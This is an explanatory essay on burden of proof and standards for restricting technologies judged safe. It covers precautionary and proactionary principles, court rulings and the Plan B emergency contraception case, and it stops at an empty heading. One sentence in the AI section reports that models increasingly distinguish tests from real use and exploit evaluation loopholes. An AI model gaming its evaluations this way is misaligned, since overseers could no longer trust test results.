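# Who Bears the Burden of Proof for Restricting a Technology Judged Safe and Feasible

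## Burden of proof, and what happens while evidence is missing

Arguments over restricting a technology, whether by banning it or by limiting who may buy it, often depend on who has to prove what. Suppose a medicines agency's own scientists find a drug safe and effective, but officials still want it sold only on prescription. Must the officials justify the prescription rule, or must the manufacturer keep justifying sale without a prescription? When neither side has much evidence, the answer decides whether the rule is adopted. The same question comes up for industrial chemicals, nuclear reactors, fertility techniques and AI models, and lawmakers have not answered it the same way for all of them.

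Who usually bears the burden of proof has also changed over time. Chemical Engineering and News' *The Burden of Proof* described an older practice in which technology counted as "innocent until proved guilty". A product was acceptable if it survived in the market and nobody had convincingly shown that it did harm. The article reported that innovators now had to show that their products were harmless, and that the standard of proof was rising. Changes in who must prove something and in how much proof is enough are different and need separate names.

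### Burden, standard and default

The burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence and convince the decision-maker. Whoever carries it loses if the evidence falls short. Lawyers divide it into a burden of production (having to present some evidence) and a burden of persuasion (losing if the evidence is evenly balanced).

In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court decided who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner for 31 years, had claimed benefits for black lung disease. The evidence was tied on whether he had the disease and whether it disabled him. An administrative judge decided both points in his favour because the Department of Labor followed a rule that gave ties to the claimant. The Court rejected the rule. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies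 decide cases, places the burden of proof on the proponent of a rule or order unless another statute provides otherwise. The Court read "burden of proof" as the burden of persuasion, so a tie now goes against the miner.

Outside the law, people seldom assign the burden of proof formally. Dare and Kingsbury (2008) quote a textbook for the common view that it still operates in ordinary argument. On this view, one side has the harder job, and if that side fails, the other side's position stands by default.

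The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, treats the choice of standard as a trade-off between wrongly holding someone liable and wrongly letting someone off. For a technology, a stricter standard lets more harmful products through if an authority has to prove harm, but keeps more harmless ones out if the developer has to prove safety.

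The default is what the law allows or forbids while the question is undecided. Kaplow gives two examples. People may not drive until the state permits it, but they remain free until a court commits them to psychiatric care.

A law can set each of these separately. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997), which uses "burden" to mean the burden of production, shows this for burden and standard with a lawsuit in which both sides hold a videotape of the disputed event. Both expect the court to find for the plaintiff if nobody plays the tape. If the defendant still doesn't play it, the court can infer that the tape would hurt him, whether the standard is 1 per cent confidence or 99 per cent. So a court may require near certainty about fault and still leave the defendant to produce the evidence.

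Whoever carries the burden of proof, the default while evidence is missing can be either permission or prohibition. A law might give the maker of a weedkiller five years to prove it harmless and permit sales in the meantime. Another law might require the authority to prove harm but halt sales during the inquiry. Either law could require proof to near certainty or only proof that the claim is more likely than not.

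### Whether a technology is safe, and whether to restrict it

Disputes about restriction mix up the safety decision, which concerns how likely a technology is to do serious harm in a stated use, with the restriction decision, which concerns whether to limit it once someone has judged it safe. People may favour limits on a safe technology because, for example, they think it is immoral, too expensive for a public health service, or likely to give its first users an unfair advantage.

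The presumption of access is the rule that people may use a technology judged safe and feasible unless someone justifies restricting it. Feasible means, roughly, that the technology works in practice at a bearable cost. The presumption applies only to the decision whether to restrict such a technology, so someone who accepts it can consistently demand that developers first prove safety to a very strict standard.

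Few people openly argue that the state should restrict a technology even though it is safe. Those who favor restriction usually argue that nobody has settled whether the technology is safe, that the wrong body settled it, or that the finding covers other uses. For example, a regulator may not accept a developer's own tests, and a finding that a sedative is safe in hospital does not cover a driver who takes it at home.

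The case for making developers prove safety rests largely on who has the evidence. Hay and Spier reason that a party with the burden of proof will present evidence only when it is favourable. On their account, the expected cost of giving a party the burden is therefore the probability that the party is right multiplied by its cost of proving it, and the court should choose the side with the lower expected cost. A developer that has designed and tested a product can usually show what it does far more cheaply than an outsider can. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues similarly about AI that the party causing a threat of irreversible damage may hold most of the information about it. It takes this argument from Judge Weeramantry's dissent in 1995, when New Zealand tried to continue the *Nuclear Tests* case against France.

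Hay and Spier assume, however, that the court sees all of the evidence or none of it. A developer may be able to show only the favourable evidence, so governments' capacity to check developers' claims matters. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that governments build this capacity, as well as requiring AI developers to demonstrate safety.

A duty to produce evidence is also a lighter burden than a limit on the product itself. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes this argument for AI, noting that large developers have already publicly committed to the most burdensome duties it proposes, such as risk assessments and staged deployment.

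None of this applies to the decision to restrict a technology. A drug company knows more than anyone about its trial results, but it has no special knowledge of why a safe drug should need a prescription. The officials who want a prescription rule know their own reasons and, by Hay and Spier's logic, can state them most easily.

### Kinds of restriction and kinds of regime

A ban forbids a technology altogether. A licence requirement forbids it until an authority approves a particular product, site or user. Limits on who may use a technology restrict it to certain groups, such as adults, doctors or vetted laboratories. Conditions of use let everyone use it but attach duties such as labelling or record-keeping. A recall takes a product back after people have started using it.

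These measures are part of wider regimes, which differ mainly in what happens when nobody has produced any evidence. In the simplified forms below, licensing, also called pre-market approval, lets each applicant win permission. A ban until shown safe prohibits a whole class of technology until a legislature or authority lifts the ban, and nobody can apply for an exception in the meantime.

| Regime | Default | Who carries the burden on safety | Result if nobody produces evidence |
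|---|---|---|---|
| Free use with later restriction | Allowed | The authority, which must show harm | Use continues |
| Notification | Allowed once the developer has given notice and any waiting period has passed | The authority, working from what the developer submits | Use begins |
| Licensing | Forbidden | The applicant | Use stays illegal |
| Ban until shown safe | Forbidden | Whoever wants the ban lifted | Use stays illegal |

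The precautionary principle points towards the lower rows. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) describes the strong form of this principle as a shift of the burden of proof on safety. The proactionary principle, which puts the burden on those who propose restrictions, points towards the top row.

### How much risk is too much

The standard of proof can be worked out from what is at stake. Let B be the benefit of a technology if it turns out harmless, H the loss if it turns out harmful, and p the probability that it is harmful. A ban yields zero. Allowing the technology yields, on average,

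(1 − p) × B − p × H

which is greater than zero when p is below B/(B + H).

If the benefit is 1 and the loss is 99, the threshold is 1/100, so allowing the technology is better than banning it only if the chance of harm is under 1 per cent. The formula is a simple version of Kaplow's balance for licensing, where the tribunal weighs harmful acts prevented against harmless acts forgone. Kaplow subtracts any benefit of the harmful act from its harm, and H should be read the same way.

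A "more likely than not" test sets the threshold at 50 per cent, which is right only when B and H are equal. Kaplow points out that no doctor would decide on surgery by asking only whether the patient is more likely than not to have the disease. The doctor would also ask how much the operation helps people who have the disease and harms people who don't.

The formula gives a standard but does not determine who should gather the evidence. It also needs a value for H, which people may dispute more fiercely than p. Two officials might agree that the chance of harm is 0.5 per cent, but one puts the loss at 99 and the other at 999. The first, whose threshold is 1 per cent, should allow the technology, and the second, whose threshold is 0.1 per cent, should ban it. More safety data will not resolve their disagreement unless it moves p above 1 per cent or below 0.1 per cent.

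### What waiting adds

An authority can also wait and find out more. With the same stakes and p at 0.5 per cent, half the threshold, allowing the technology at once is worth 0.995 − 0.495 = 0.50. A test might show for certain whether the technology is harmful, but delay access long enough to lose a tenth of the benefit. If the technology is harmless, people get 0.9 instead of 1. If it is harmful, the authority bans it and nobody loses anything. Testing first is therefore worth 0.995 × 0.9, or about 0.90, which is better than allowing the technology at once, although even that is better than a ban.

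| Chance of harm | Allow at once | Ban | Test first, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.95 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.00 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 10% | −9.00 | 0 | 0.81 |

Only when the chance of harm falls to about 0.1 per cent does the test stop being worth its delay.

Real tests are imperfect, but even if this one missed half of all harmful technologies, it would be worth about 0.65 at a 0.5 per cent chance of harm. A delay in which the authority learned nothing would be worth 0.40, less than immediate access. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a related choice for firms adopting AI. A firm can deploy a system, wait, or pay a limited cost for a trial before committing irreversibly. The trial has value only because it changes what the firm can do when it makes the later decision.

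The figure of 0.90 also assumes that officials will lift the restriction if the test comes out well. The more likely they are to keep it anyway, the smaller the advantage of testing first, and once the chance of that passes about 44 per cent, immediate access is the better choice. Supporters of the presumption of access therefore have a reason to accept a test, provided that someone will have to justify any restriction that continues after it.

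### Harm that cannot be undone

The calculation so far assumes that wrongly allowing the technology leads to the full loss of 99, but the loss is often smaller. If an authority can spot the damage early and recall the product, so that the loss is only 5, then allowing the technology at a 0.5 per cent chance of harm is worth 0.97. That is more than the test is worth, and the threshold for a ban rises to about 17 per cent. Recall then provides much of the protection that testing would otherwise provide. When harm is irreversible, the authority has no such second chance, and the case for testing first is much stronger.

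Few changes are irreversible in the strictest sense. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls a societal change practically irreversible if no group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it, and gives the effect of nuclear weapons on conflict between great powers as an example. Delay can also do permanent harm. Patients may die while a drug that would have helped them is under review, and any estimate of the harm caused by testing has to include those deaths.

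*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies the case where nobody can scale a technology back. In the model, people learn about the technology both by expanding its use and by waiting. Expansion risks locking in a dangerous technology, while waiting postpones the gains. The firm in charge may not bear all of the harm, or may take an outsized share of the gains. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a middle course between free use and a ban, in which the authority caps how far the firm may expand in each period and revises the cap as evidence comes in. The cap follows the path the authority would choose if it ran the technology itself, and a firm that knows of further danger can go slower. They prove that this policy gives society the best guaranteed result across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences the model allows it to have. The proof assumes that the authority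 can fully enforce the cap, a strong assumption for most technologies.

It is especially strong for some kinds of AI. General-purpose AI models can perform a wide variety of tasks, and frontier models are those at or near the highest capability yet reached. Developers add safeguards inside or around a model to block, detect or limit harmful use or behaviour. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, are public.

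*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. It also reports that testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can repair a safeguard or withdraw the model if a test missed something. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot take their copies back, and a cap on further expansion no longer restricts anyone.

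## The precautionary principle and its opposite, the proactionary principle

In its strongest versions, the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on people who want to use a technology, while the proactionary principle puts it on people who want to restrict one. Many governments have endorsed a precautionary principle, but their versions differ. MacLeod's *Unifying the Precautionary Principle* (2004) compared nine formulations and found that they shared little beyond a call to act against possible harm before the evidence is complete.

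### The Rio Declaration and the Wingspread Statement

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is one of the milder versions of the precautionary principle. Under it, a government facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as its reason for postponing cost-effective measures to protect the environment.

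Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A government may still decline to restrict a pesticide because the restriction would cost too much or because the likely damage is minor. The principle doesn't mention the burden of proof, so a country whose regulators must prove harm can comply by accepting somewhat weaker proof from them.

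The Wingspread Statement is much more demanding. In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) and its partners brought together 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. The statement they agreed on, published in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. It also calls for the burden of proof to fall on whoever proposes the activity, not on the public. It does not require the threat to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective.

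The participants objected that existing policy gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove, after the damage, what had caused it. An appendix published by California's environmental agency (CalEPA, 2016) contains the same complaint.

The Wingspread Statement contains two rules, one about taking measures and one about the burden of proof. MacLeod argues that people often confuse them. Banning a pesticide is direct action against a hazard, whereas making its manufacturer prove it safe is indirect, because the manufacturer may succeed and keep selling it. The severity of the reversed burden depends on how much the manufacturer has to prove, though some writers treat it as the most extreme form of precaution. Advocates of an activity must show that its risks "aren't unreasonable" under one formulation in MacLeod's list, and that it will do no harm under another, a standard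 few products could meet.

The Wingspread Statement doesn't set a standard of proof, so its supporters have supplied their own. SEHN's summary requires those responsible for an activity to vouch that it is harmless. Sierra Club's *We support the precautionary principle* (2001) also requires proof of harmlessness, and adds the Rio Declaration's clause on scientific uncertainty without the word "cost-effective".

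### The proactionary principle

Max More, a transhumanist philosopher who wants people to use technology to overcome human biological limits, wrote the proactionary principle after a 2004 summit that criticised the precautionary principle. *The Proactionary Principle* (2004) lists seven factors to weigh before restricting a technology. A revised version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), lists ten. In both, More starts from the value to humanity of the freedom to innovate and concludes that the "burden of proof therefore belongs to those who propose restrictive measures."

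| Matter | Wingspread Statement | Proactionary principle (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | On the proponent of the activity | On those who propose restrictions |
| When to consider restriction | When an activity raises threats of harm | Only when the probability and severity of harm are both significant |
| Incomplete evidence | Take measures even so | Deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones |
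| Costs of restriction | No clause | Count lost opportunities as fully as direct effects |
| Alternatives | Examine the full range, including no action | Consider all reasonable ones, including no action |
| Who takes part | An open and democratic process that includes those affected | An open process that takes account of those affected |
| Later review | No clause | Set a trigger for revisiting the decision |

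Both documents call for openness and a comparison of alternatives, but they differ on the burden of proof, the losses caused by restriction, and later review. The review clause matters for a technology that has passed its safety tests, because it gives officials an occasion to lift a restriction they might otherwise leave in place.

More directs some of his criticism at a stricter rule than the Wingspread Statement. This rule, for which he gives no source, would permit no new technology unless science can prove that no harm will result. He warns that wide use of the precautionary principle in the past would have left humanity without electricity, X-rays or chlorinated water. This argument is most persuasive against the stricter rule, since the Wingspread Statement applies only when there is a threat of harm. But the Statement sets no minimum for how likely or serious the threat must be, and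 X-rays and chlorine both carry some risk.

More's own test for considering restrictions has the opposite weakness. It requires the harm to be both severe and significantly probable, which could exclude unlikely catastrophes. If the possible loss is 999 times the benefit, a 0.2 per cent chance of harm is enough to favour a ban, but many people would not call that chance significant.

The two principles disagree most directly about who must show that a technology is safe. If the developer has already shown that, the Wingspread Statement's version of the precautionary principle gives little reason for further limits, because it applies only to threats to health or the environment. More's proactionary principle still applies, because it puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a restriction, whether the reason is safety, morality or cost. Someone could therefore follow the precautionary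 principle until a technology passes its safety review and the proactionary principle afterwards.

### Mill's presumption in favour of liberty

The idea that restrictions need justifying is much older than More. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that in practical matters the burden of proof "is supposed to be with those who are against liberty". He compared this presumption to the rule that a prosecutor must prove a murder charge. He thought his readers already accepted it, so he did not defend it at length, but he complained that they refused to apply it to women.

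Mill described two presumptions, one in favour of freedom and one in favour of treating people alike. A law that denies a freedom to one group has to overcome both. On this view, a rule that lets only some people use a safe technology needs a reason for restricting it and a reason for treating people differently.

The presumption is weaker when other people are at risk. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that a person's conduct leaves the "province of liberty" when it causes definite damage, or a definite risk of damage, to someone else. Society may then interfere, though Mill added that harm to others does not always justify it. For example, people who win a competitive examination harm those who lose, but he would not have restricted examinations for that reason.

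Mill treated trade as a social act, which society may in principle regulate. A company that wants to sell a product therefore cannot rely on his argument for individual liberty, though its customers sometimes can. Mill objected to restrictions on the sale of poisons because they limited the freedom of buyers, many of whom had legitimate uses for the poisons.

Even though poisons could help a murderer, Mill looked for the rules that would burden honest buyers least. He thought the law could require a warning label, since no buyer would object to knowing that the contents were poisonous. It could also require the seller to record the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. He rejected requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would always make the poison expensive to obtain and sometimes make it unobtainable.

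### The cost of benefits forgone

Another argument for a presumption of access is that the harm done by a restriction is hard to see. Doctors can often identify the patients a drug has injured, but nobody can identify those who would have survived if a good drug had arrived two years earlier. Officials who fear blame therefore have a reason to refuse or delay approval. More's clause on lost opportunities would require them to count both groups.

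MacLeod describes a proposal by some advocates of precaution to reverse the usual priorities of scientific testing. Scientists ordinarily try hardest to avoid false positives, such as calling a harmless chemical harmful. Under the proposal, they would instead try hardest to avoid false negatives, such as calling a harmful chemical harmless. Testing would then detect more dangers but also produce more false alarms, and a false alarm about a useful pesticide or vaccine can also lead to deaths.

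Counting lost benefits affects how much risk is worth accepting, but it doesn't settle who should produce the evidence. A medicines agency can take full account of the patients who die during a review and still require the manufacturer to run the trials. Lost benefits are a stronger argument against further delay once a product has passed that review, because its expected harm is then small and people without access still lose the benefit.

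### The reversal test

People may also oppose a change out of status quo bias, which Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. They consider a medically safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence, and ask only whether its long-term consequences would be good. Their example assumes medical safety, as the presumption of access does.

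They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers as evidence of the bias. One group had much more reliable service than the other, and researchers asked both to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose the combination they already had and 5.7 per cent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep it and only 5.8 per cent chose the other group's more reliable service.

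The reversal test works as follows:

1. Take a proposal to change some quantity, such as average intelligence, that critics expect to have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask the critics whether a change in the opposite direction would also be bad.
3. If they say yes, ask them to explain why the present level is better than one slightly higher or slightly lower.
4. If they have no good explanation, suspect status quo bias.

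Critics who reject both a small increase and a small decrease in a quantity are claiming that either change would make the consequences worse, which means that the present level is a local optimum. Bostrom and Ord argue that only a few of the possible levels can be local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present level were one of them. They therefore put the burden of proof on the critics.

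Critics can meet that burden by showing, for example, that evolution has brought a trait close to its best value, as it probably has with the size of the heart relative to the body. Bostrom and Ord doubt that this holds for intelligence, because modern life makes different demands from life in the Pleistocene and because evolution selects for reproduction rather than happiness.

Critics can also object to the cost of making a change. The metric system may be better than American units, yet switching could cost more than it is worth. Bostrom and Ord accept that making everyone four inches taller might be a mistake for this reason, since clothes, vehicles and buildings are made for people of current heights. But they argue that such costs occur once, while the benefits of higher intelligence would be permanent.

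Another possible defence of the status quo is that, although the present level may not be the best one, an attempt to improve it could go badly wrong. Bostrom and Ord reply that the change could also bring unexpected gains, so uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. If a change has an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 8, its expected value is +1. If the possible loss is 12, the expected value is −1, which favours the status quo.

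A second version, the double reversal test, is meant to address these defences together. In its thought experiment, a poison enters the water supply and will slightly lower everyone's intelligence. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that would permanently raise it by the same amount, and most people would agree to use it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so intelligence will rise above its original level unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent that. The result is the same as if people had used the therapy without any poisoning, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong initial case for using it even when there is no poison.

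They also apply the test to fairness. If only wealthy people could afford the treatment, critics who object to the inequality would have to consider whether slight brain damage among the wealthy would be an improvement. The test is less useful for people of average welfare. Raising or lowering their welfare would increase inequality, so their current position is a local optimum for equality.

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord missed a way of meeting the burden, and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they thought. Bostrom and Ord's own account shows some of the test's limits. It applies to quantities that can go up or down, but many decisions about technology don't involve such a quantity. A new weedkiller, for example, has no obvious opposite. The test is also weaker for large changes,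 and it doesn't deal fully with objections based on rights or duties. Some critics also pass the test. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because it gives parents too much control over their children, and he appears to think that parents already have too much.

### Irreversible harm and the vulnerable world

The case for precaution is strongest where a mistake cannot be undone. Max More prefers the common law, which makes people pay for the injuries they cause in proportion to the risk they could have foreseen. That works when victims can trace their injury to a company able to pay, but it works poorly for an illness that appears 30 years after exposure or for damage larger than the company's assets. Developers also have better access to the evidence, which is another reason to ask them for proof before the harm occurs.

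Nick Bostrom, whose reversal test supports access, also made one of the most far-reaching arguments for control. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back because they cannot easily forget an invention.

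One of Bostrom's examples is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real ones need enriched uranium or plutonium, which few groups can produce. If a small group could build one with ordinary materials, some group would eventually destroy a city, and others would follow. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. States now have limited ability to stop individuals from acting in secret, and the world has no reliable way to solve its most serious cooperation problems. Bostrom does not claim to have proved the hypothesis, but he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

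This is a problem for the presumption of access. A technology can be safe for nearly everyone who uses it and still be disastrous if one user in a million wants to cause mass death. A safety finding that covers only ordinary use would miss this danger, so developers of such a technology would have to show that it is safe in the hands of the worst people likely to obtain it.

However, the argument does not support caution about every invention, because most technologies give nobody the power to destroy a city. Bostrom himself doubts that a general halt to technological development is feasible or desirable, and suggests slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up those that protect against them. He also discusses stronger remedies, including extensive surveillance and much more powerful global institutions. These carry grave dangers too, including tyranny, and their supporters would also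 have to justify them.

### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to the precautionary principle on the grounds that precautions can themselves be dangerous. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) and *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that a strong version of the principle forbids every option, including regulation and doing nothing. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Strict testing of medicines keeps harmful drugs from patients but delays good ones. If any possible harm is enough to require precaution, officials can neither approve a new drug nor delay it.

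Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They pay attention to dangers that come easily to mind, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and tend to think of nature as benign. The same problem affects the Wingspread rule, which places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. A ban on a pesticide also has proponents, and it too may endanger health. If both sides must prove their proposals harmless, neither can succeed. Defenders of the rule therefore need a reason to treat the two proposals differently. They might reply that the manufacturer has better evidence, or that poor harvests are easier to reverse than the extinction of a species.

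Other philosophers answer Sunstein by limiting when the principle applies. Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) applies it only when decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and cannot accept the possible outcomes of the other options. John Rawls set out these conditions for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner adds that the dangers must be realistic. This answers Sunstein when only one option threatens an unacceptable outcome, but the rule would not cover most drugs and household products.

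Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), says that any usable version of the principle must specify how much harm and how much evidence call for which precaution. He also requires the precaution to be proportionate, which means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the same version of the principle does not also forbid it, and efficiency requires officials to choose the less costly of the consistent precautions. For example, a rule that covers only credible threats of thousands of deaths could justify restricting a pesticide that poses such a threat, unless the restriction posed a credible threat of famine. A small rise in food prices would not rule out the restriction.

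These limits address the objection that the principle forbids everything, but they require those who invoke it to show that a serious danger is realistic before the developer has to disprove it. In legal terms, critics of a technology carry an initial burden of production, and the developer may then carry the burden of persuasion. Sunstein himself accepts a limited rule of this kind for catastrophic risks whose probabilities nobody can estimate.

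### How tribunals have treated precaution

Courts have also required some evidence of danger. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), Pfizer asked the European Court of First Instance to annul an EU ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. The Council of the European Union had withdrawn the drug's authorisation in 1998 because it was concerned that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people and make related human medicines less effective. The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned the product.

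The court held that authorities may not base a preventive measure on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning conjecture that has not been scientifically verified. They may act before they have conclusive proof, provided that the available scientific data adequately support the risk and they have assessed it as thoroughly as the circumstances allow. The Council was free to depart from its scientific committee's opinion, but it had to give reasons and rely on evidence of at least comparable scientific weight. The court found that it had done so and upheld the ban. The authorities therefore bore a burden of proof even under the precautionary principle, though a much lighter one than having to prove that virginiamycin was harming people.

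The World Trade Organization (WTO) panel in *European Communities – Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2006), usually called *EC-Biotech*, dealt with restrictions on genetically modified crops. The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained about delays in European approvals and about bans by Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg. EU scientific committees had assessed the banned products favourably before their approval and had not changed their conclusions after reviewing the six countries' reasons for the bans.

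WTO rules normally require a government to base such a ban on a risk assessment, but they allow provisional measures when there is too little scientific evidence to make one. The panel reasoned that the evidence was sufficient because the EU committees had been able to assess the risks, so the countries could not rely on this provision. Their bans broke the rules because no risk assessment supported them.

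The panel put the burden of proof on the complaining countries, which had to show that the bans did not qualify as provisional measures. They succeeded because the EU's own assessments were already on record. A favourable assessment thus made it harder to defend a ban by claiming that too little was known. The panel accepted, however, that a government may respond cautiously to uncertainty that remains within a risk assessment. It did not decide whether genetically modified crops are safe in general or whether the precautionary principle is part of general international law.

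Directive 2015/412 later gave EU members another way to restrict the growing of an approved genetically modified crop. They can do so for reasons such as land use or agricultural policy, but these must be separate from the environmental risks that EU scientists have assessed. The developer must still satisfy the EU that the crop is safe before it is approved. A government that then wants to restrict it must justify the measure, which has to be proportionate and non-discriminatory.

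### The right to science

Human rights law also calls on governments to justify some limits on science. The 1966 International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and requires states to respect the freedom indispensable for research. The UN committee that monitors the treaty interpreted these provisions in *General Comment No. 25* (2020). Its general comments are influential but do not bind states as the treaty does.

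According to the committee, the state bears a strict burden of justifying any limit on the content of scientific research. Limits on the wider right to take part in science and enjoy its applications must have a basis in law, promote the general welfare and be proportionate. If several measures would achieve the purpose, the state should choose the least restrictive.

The same document endorses the precautionary principle, which it takes to mean that when an action may cause unacceptable harm to people or the environment, states should act to avoid or reduce that harm without waiting for full scientific certainty. The committee counts harm as unacceptable if, for example, it threatens human life or health, or is serious and effectively irreversible. It adds that precaution should not prevent beneficial scientific progress, and that in controversial cases the public should learn about the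 risks and help decide whether to accept them.

The strict burden covers the content of research, so it would apply to a law that forbids scientists to study a subject. A law against selling a finished product would fall under the more general requirements. The state would still need a legitimate purpose and a proportionate measure, but the committee does not say how strong the state's evidence must be.

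## Emergency contraception in the United States, a drug found safe but still restricted

In December 2011 the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that girls and women of any age could safely use Plan B One-Step, an emergency contraceptive, without seeing a doctor. The same day, the health secretary ordered the agency to keep requiring a prescription for anyone under 17. The case that followed was almost entirely about the restriction, because neither side disputed that the drug was safe and effective.

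### The prescription rule

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first show the FDA that the drug is safe and effective. The FDA can refuse approval if the data do not show that the drug is safe when used as its proposed label describes. This licensing system puts the burden of proof on the maker, and some proposals for AI models would copy it.

The decision to require a prescription for an approved drug is separate from approval and has its own test. The U.S. Code (2010) requires a prescription when a drug's toxicity, or the way people have to use it, makes it unsafe without a licensed practitioner's supervision, or when the drug's approval limits it to supervised use. Moral disapproval of a drug's users is not a ground for requiring a prescription. The government may remove the requirement when it is not needed to protect public health. In *Tummino v. Hamburg*,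 the 2013 judgment on Plan B, Judge Edward Korman quoted a 1951 Senate report on the law's purpose, which was to spare pharmacists and the public needless restrictions on drugs that people can use safely without a doctor.

The default still favours restriction. Under a federal regulation, the eCFR's *Prescription-exemption procedure*, a drug the FDA approved only for prescription use stays on prescription until the agency exempts it. The agency must do so once the commissioner finds the prescription requirement unnecessary to protect public health. In practice, the company that wants to sell the drug without a prescription usually pays for a label comprehension study, which tests whether people understand the instructions, and an actual use study, which tests whether they follow them.

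The law accepts only safety as a reason to require a prescription, but the requirement stays in force until someone persuades the FDA that safety doesn't require it. The dispute over Plan B arose from the tension between these two principles.

### Plan B from 1999 to 2011

Plan B contains levonorgestrel, a synthetic hormone that can delay ovulation and hinder sperm. Its known side effects are mild, such as nausea and headache. The drug works best within 24 hours of unprotected sex, though it may have some effect for up to 72, so a woman who waits two days for a doctor's appointment may lose much of the benefit.

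The FDA approved Plan B for prescription use in 1999. Two years later, campaigners filed a citizen petition asking the agency to allow sale without a prescription at all ages. The manufacturer then applied for the same change. On 16 December 2003, the FDA's committee of outside experts voted unanimously that Plan B was safe for use without a prescription. The members also voted 27 to 1 that the manufacturer's actual use study applied to the whole population of likely users, and 23 to 4 for approval without limits on age or place of sale.

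The FDA refused, although it had followed its advisers on every such application for the previous ten years. After officials told the manufacturer that approval for all ages was very unlikely, the company proposed an age limit. In July 2006 the FDA's lawyer told the court that federal law had no category between prescription and non-prescription drugs. A few days later, just before a Senate hearing on the president's nominee for commissioner, the agency announced that it could approve sales to women of 18 and over within weeks.

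| Date | Who could buy without a prescription | What led to the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nobody | The FDA approved Plan B for prescription use only |
| 2006 | Women of 18 and over, with proof of age | The FDA approved a revised application |
| 2009 | Women of 17 and over, with proof of age | A court order |
| April 2013 | Anyone of 15 or over, with proof of age (Plan B One-Step only) | The FDA approved a new application from the manufacturer |
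| June 2013 | Anyone (Plan B One-Step only) | The FDA complied with a second court order |

Korman (2009) issued the order in *Tummino v. Torti*, a lawsuit that supporters of the petition had brought four years earlier. He found that the FDA had given in to political pressure from the White House. He ordered access for 17-year-olds because the evidence that had justified sales to 18-year-olds applied equally to them. He left the decision on younger girls to the FDA, which took almost three years to make it.

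Meanwhile Teva Women's Health, which had acquired the drug, applied in February 2011 to sell the one-pill version, Plan B One-Step, to all ages without a prescription. FDA reviewers, including obstetricians and paediatricians, found that adolescents could use it properly without help from a health professional. In *Statement from FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg, M.D. on Plan B One-Step*, Hamburg (2011) agreed with them but announced that she had received a memorandum that morning from Kathleen Sebelius, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, directing her to refuse the application. According to a *New York Times* report that Korman quotes, no cabinet member had publicly overruled the FDA before. The agency rejected the citizen petition five days later.

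### The secretary's reason

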